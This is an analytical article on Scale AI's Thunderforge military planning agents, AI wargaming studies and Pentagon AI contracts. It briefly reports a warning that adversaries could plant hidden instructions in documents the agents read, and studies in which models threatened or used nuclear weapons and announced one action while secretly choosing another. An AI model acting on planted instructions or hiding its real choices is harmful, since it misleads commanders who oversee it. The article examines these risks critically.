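An enemy makes this worse, because it will look for the assumption the plan depends on. One remedy is to let a language model play the enemy. Johns Hopkins has a second tool, SAGE, in which chatbots can replace some or all of the human players. James Miller, a former Pentagon official who now works at the laboratory, admitted that games with no humans in them tend to "go off the rails". An article in Defense One (2025) makes a more basic objection, that even a team of human experts imitating an adversary is not the adversary.

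Mara defended all-AI games as a way to turn up odd possibilities for people to think about, not to find "the answer". That seems about right. Scale AI promises more in its paper, which describes a planning "multiverse" of up to hundreds of thousands of simulated variations, from which planners pick the course of action most likely to succeed. Such a ranking can be no more reliable than the simulation of the enemy.

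### In the loop or on the loop

Scale wants human planners to move from what it calls "in the loop", where they approve every action, to "on the loop", where they supervise, set goals and step in when necessary. Tadross told IEEE Spectrum that planners would stop micromanaging a single process and apply their judgement to the options that the agents generated. Tadross and Jonker argue that this change leaves people in control and frees them from processing data.

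The argument is reasonable for a planning tool, because Thunderforge's agents produce recommendations and a commander still has to approve a course of action under the joint planning process. But Scale's paper uses the same phrase for weapons. It notes that air defense systems such as Patriot already engage incoming threats faster than people can react, and it predicts that more systems will move "on the loop" or even "off the loop", where they run on preset rules. It says that individual targeting, urban operations and escalatory strategic effects will probably still need a direct human decision, even if that takes longer. Stars and Stripes reported that arms control campaigners want humans to keep direct control of weapons generally.

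Planning software could make approval a formality. A commander who gets a polished comparison of three options may never learn about a fourth that the agents discarded, or about the assumption that ranked one option first. Scale's paper acknowledges part of this risk, warning that an enemy could plant hidden instructions in documents the agents read, and that hurried staff might then approve a plausible but wrong plan. It also warns that a model's convincing explanation of its reasoning can hide an error. A useful audit trail would therefore record which databases the agents queried, what they entered into the simulator and what came back, rather than rely on such explanations.

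Checking also takes people who know the models. Scale says that planners will be able to run simulations without specialists, who can then turn to harder problems. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, argues for smaller, faster staffs but adds that they need human experts to verify the AI's recommendations and take over if networks fail. Strohmeyer works at Scale, and the Pentagon's AI office paid for the report. If commands cut the simulation specialists first, they will lose the people best able to notice when someone has used a model for a problem it does not fit.

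The Scale paper describes agents as mature and ready for immediate use, yet it also says that standard measures of AI reliability are immature and that commanders' "justifiable confidence" still has to be engineered. As a good example of what commanders would need, it describes a 2020 test of image recognition on security cameras by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI center at the time. The software spotted intruders at least as well as human guards in bright daylight or full darkness, but much worse at dawn and dusk. In its model card, JAIC therefore recommended halving the guard force in bright daylight and full darkness and using the maximum at dawn and dusk. To test planning agents, Scale sensibly proposes having staffs with agents compete against staffs without them.

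### Do language models escalate?

If agents suggest courses of action or play the enemy, how they behave in a crisis matters. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in 21 teams. An expanded version has 214 experts in 48 teams and adds GPT-4o. The results below are from the smaller, published version.

Each team advised the U.S. president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats surrounded an American carrier group. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to plan a response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams playing the same game, which had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of them about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. Both models were more likely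 than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but also more likely to use the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire automatically, while GPT-4 tended to use it only for targeting.

Two other findings bear more directly on Thunderforge. The simulated team members hardly argued, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony". Agents that agree so easily would be poor critics of a plan. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no significant difference to the results. A simulated enemy with that flaw would behave much the same whoever led it. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better at both.

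In another simulated Taiwan crisis, however, NSI's *Artificial Instinct* found that the humans repeatedly escalated while the AI played defensively.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in 21 games between two nuclear-armed states, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders. Each turn, a model announced an action and then secretly chose its real one, which could be different. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

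GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. That is worrying for software that staffs would use under time pressure, but Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. The games also had winners and losers, which may have encouraged the models to escalate rather than concede, and playing them is a different job from advising a planning staff.

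*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study, and four of its seven authors work at Scale. It put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, since every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

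The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether experts would be more consistent. The fixed list of answers also left out options such as asking for more information. Still, a planner who asks once could be advised to make a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asks the same question could get a milder recommendation. Thunderforge could reveal this inconsistency by running each question several times and showing how the answers varied. If it merges the answers into a single view, as Tadross described, the planner may never see that the agents disagreed.

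## Thunderforge in use and Scale's larger contracts, April 2025 to December 2026

INDOPACOM first used AI tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise in April 2025, a month after Scale won the Thunderforge award. In Pacific Sentry, the headquarters and its subordinate commands fight a simulated enemy, and performing well helps the subordinate commands get certified as ready for combat. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that Bob Stephenson, INDOPACOM's director of requirements and resources, described the command's plans at a Scale conference before the second part of the two-part 2025 exercise.

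Stephenson said the staff were already using language models to assess courses of action. These were "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In the next phase, the command would combine them with Thunderforge's agents and simulations. Stephenson wanted AI to eventually help the staff understand a battle as it happened and judge how their own side was doing.

The April part was therefore a trial of models already available, not of Thunderforge. There appears to be no public account of how Thunderforge performed in the second part or whether its agents were ready in time. Even a smooth exercise would be weak evidence that the software improves plans, unless another staff did the same work without it.

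In January 2026, Scale AI still called Thunderforge a prototype and wrote that it was being tested at INDOPACOM and EUCOM. Little else is public about EUCOM's use of it, and no EUCOM official seems to have described a trial or its results.

Scale was more confident in July, when it pitched the same technology to European governments. *The Agentic Coalition* (Scale AI, 2026) calls the company's agents "already proven" in American pilot systems and "already working in U.S. combatant commands". But the paper also describes the planning agents as "under development and testing" and leaves the operational evidence to later papers. A pilot can work while it is still being tested, but Scale had not yet published anything to support the claim that the agents were proven.

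By December 2026, neither DIU nor Scale appeared to have announced the larger production contract that could follow a successful prototype. This doesn't mean the prototype failed, since commands may now be able to buy Scale's planning software through a separate Pentagon agreement.

### The claim of 36% faster planning

The only public performance figure for this work comes from a Scale AI advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. In autumn 2026, the company used it to offer military planners an eBook with "real-world results" from Thunderforge, and promised to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%".

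*Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America item that seems to summarise a promotion for the same eBook on Breaking Defense, gives a narrower version of the claim. It reports that "a leading defense research organization" independently tested planning teams, and that the teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. Mission analysis, in which the staff works out what a task requires, is only the second of the seven planning steps.

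The study does not seem to be public. The promotional material omits the name of the research organisation, the number of teams, the software they used, their task and who scored the results. The eBook, which Scale gives to readers who register, may contain more detail.

Mission analysis is only one part of planning, so cutting its time by 36% would shorten the whole process by much less. If mission analysis took ten hours of a 40-hour planning job, the cut would save 3.6 hours, or 9% of the total. Even software that did mission analysis instantly would save only 25%. To justify its advertisement, Scale would need evidence that the other steps also became faster.

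"36% faster" is also ambiguous. If it means teams did 1.36 times as much work per hour, a ten-hour job would take about 7.4 hours, which is only 26% less time.

The number of teams matters because some staffs are quicker than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that times for a ten-hour task typically vary by 2.5 hours from team to team (the standard deviation). With four teams using AI and four working without it, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 hours, more than the 3.6 hours saved. With 16 teams on each side, the margin would fall to about 1.8 hours, small enough to make the result convincing. The claim about quality also depends on whether the graders knew which teams had used AI.

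Even a sound result would not test Scale's main argument. Scale wrote in its July paper that the near-term advantage of planning agents lay in wargaming and simulation rather than faster staff work. Mission analysis comes before both wargaming and simulation. A better test would measure how long teams take to set up and run a simulation, and whether they find more of the flaws that experts have planted in a plan.

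### What the Air Force found

The Air Force has published more about its own trials of AI planning tools, a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). It ran three in 2025 and claimed after the first that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In the second, held in July, teams had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to build their tools. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), people working in the usual way produced three options in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per option.

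Two official accounts of the quality of those options differ in tone. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives an example in which the software recommended a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

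An officer could easily miss an error like that, especially in a long list. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, people would have to check all 300 to find the 90 or so bad ones, so generating them faster would save little time.

The third trial, in September, covered a broader range of problems, including planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

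Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, then explained why the comparison was hard on the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under time pressure. Most participants knew Air Force air operations, but the problems also involved other kinds of forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot or misremembered under stress.

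The software had more help, because the company behind the 97% score had cleaned up the data beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its tool could use. A headquarters may not have time for that in a real crisis. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

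The handling of weather is another reason to be cautious about the 97% score. Claude's example from July was an error about cloud, but the September simulation did not fully include weather. Human organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, so the score doesn't establish that the developers had fixed the earlier problem.

The Air Force continued the trials in 2026. DefenseScoop reported that a larger wargame in May showed AI could significantly improve command and control. Another experiment had ended by September, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026).

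### A student experiment on mission analysis

An experiment at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College comes closer to the step in Scale's claim. Weist and Kepley (2026), in *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, compared 14 students doing mission analysis by hand with two students using AI agents they had built on Palantir's Vantage platform. One agent read the orders and the Army's doctrine, another analyzed the enemy and the terrain, and a third combined their findings into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. The pair later added a fourth agent to write the briefing.

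The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The two with AI took two hours, or four person-hours, and spent half of that time setting up the agents. Weist and Kepley judged the AI's problem and mission statements clearer than the human ones.

The AI briefing was less complete, however. The agents could describe an obstacle map in words but could not draw one, and they left out risk assessments because their instructions had not covered them. Weist and Kepley rated the briefing 60% equivalent to the human version, or 90% without the slides that relied on graphics. They defined 100% as an exact match with the human work, which is an odd standard because an AI statement better than the students' would score below 100%. The experiment also had only one team on each side, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from the students' skill.

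Neither the Air Force trials nor the student experiment tested Thunderforge itself. The Air Force trials used short tactical problems, while Thunderforge is for planning across a whole theatre, where much of the work is finding data in old systems. The student experiment used Palantir's platform and a classroom scenario. Neither involved agents that run the Pentagon's own simulation models, which is Thunderforge's central feature. The results do make a large time saving on mission analysis plausible, so Scale's figure of 36% is not excessive for that step. Both also found gaps that measuring speed alone would have missed.

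Intelligence work may be harder to speed up than the written parts of mission analysis. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, praises AI for recognising targets in images. But he says developers have continually overpromised automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". In this view, AI can find material for analysts more quickly but does not replace their judgement.

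### When a model becomes unavailable

In early 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. INDOPACOM had built AI into its headquarters more than a year before and relied heavily on the company's models. Less than two weeks after the directive, Stephenson asked a conference audience in Honolulu what happens when you concentrate on one model and suddenly cannot use it. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* reports that the command had been planning since the previous September to become "model-neutral", or able to switch between suppliers. Stephenson said this work was now going faster.

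No public source says that Thunderforge itself ran on Claude. DIU had named Microsoft as the project's language model supplier, and Stephenson was speaking about the headquarters in general. In January, before the order, Scale had recommended combining models from several sources rather than depending on one or a few. That was good advice for a customer in INDOPACOM's position, and it also suited Scale, which sells software that connects models to their users.

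When a command replaces the model in a planning agent, it should retest the whole process, not just the new model's connection to existing software. The agent has to choose the right database, enter the right values in a simulator and report the results faithfully, and a new model may do any of these differently. Instructions that the staff refined for one model may also work badly with another. A stable set of hidden test questions, like the ones Scale was to build under its 2024 contract, would help with retesting.

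Vincent reported that the wider Pentagon went through the same change, and that Emil Michael expected it to be complete on classified networks by the end of September 2026. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind.

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In late August, a federal district judge ruled against the government, calling its actions "illegal and baseless". But Michael said the designation still stood because a second case, before the appeals court in Washington, was undecided. A command that had switched models in March could have faced another change of rules a few months later, which is a practical reason to be able to switch in either direction.

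### What the $500 million agreement covers

While Thunderforge remained in testing, Scale's other military business grew. In August 2025, the Army gave the company a $99.5 million contract for AI research and development. In September, CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, signed a five-year, $100 million agreement with Scale (Collins, 2025). In May 2026, CDAO raised the agreement's value to $500 million.

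The $500 million is a ceiling, the most that the department can order under the agreement, though Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) describes this as a $500 million contract. CDAO has not promised to spend it, and Scale earns money only when a military unit signs a project agreement and provides funds. Spending may fall far short of the ceiling. Scale's 2022 agreement had a $249 million ceiling and, three years later, no recorded spending. The new ceiling also replaces the $100 million one, so adding the two would count the same agreement twice.

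The evidence of demand is better this time. Harris, Scale's head of defense, wrote that demand had exceeded the original ceiling, which would mean units wanted more than $100 million of work within eight months. Tadross told Bloomberg Government that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first deal. Neither said how much the department had paid. If it spent the full $500 million evenly over five years, Scale would receive $100 million a year.

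Any part of the department can use the agreement to buy any Scale product without holding a new competition. The buyer sends its money to a central contracting office, pays prices that Scale and CDAO have already negotiated, and may get some of the cost back from CDAO. It can buy Donovan, labelled images for training computer vision systems, short engineering projects, or a platform for adapting and testing language models. The products are available on unclassified, secret and top secret networks.

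The arrangement saves months of procurement, but it removes a step where a buyer would normally compare Scale with its rivals. That makes independent testing more important, and one of the products Scale sells through the arrangement is its own testing software.

Harris listed customers in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, defense agencies and the secretary's offices, but did not mention INDOPACOM, EUCOM or Thunderforge. The project agreements covered computer vision and data work as well as software for decision-making. The higher ceiling therefore suggests that the Pentagon wants to buy from Scale, but it is weak evidence of how well Thunderforge works.

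### Competition from GenAI.mil

Scale also competes with a service that the Pentagon already offers its staff. In December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, which gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Before the launch, Michael had said that less than 2% of the department's workforce used AI in their jobs.

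OpenAI's military version handles long documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and users can build custom versions of it for repeated tasks. This overlaps with much of what Scale first offered through Donovan, so an officer who only needs to summarise a report or draft a memo now has little reason to ask for a separate product. Scale can no longer count on classified access to set it apart, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also signed agreements covering classified networks in May 2026, the same week that Scale's contract ceiling rose (The Next Web, *Scale AI wins $500m Pentagon contract*, 2026).

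GenAI.mil still had limits in autumn 2026. The department had cleared the service's models for sensitive but unclassified data, but war plans are usually classified. One official complained to Vincent that other software had no way to call the models and that building agents on the service was impossible. The official claimed to do in 20 minutes at home, with a paid Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. But some agent-building may have been possible, because in July the GenAI.mil task force had trained Pacific Fleet sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

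As GenAI.mil improves, Scale will find it harder to charge for general chat and drafting. It has a stronger position in labelled military data, which a chatbot does not replace, and in connecting agents to classified databases and simulators. Thunderforge is Scale's main attempt to make those connections, so the company has a commercial reason to publish a proper test of it.
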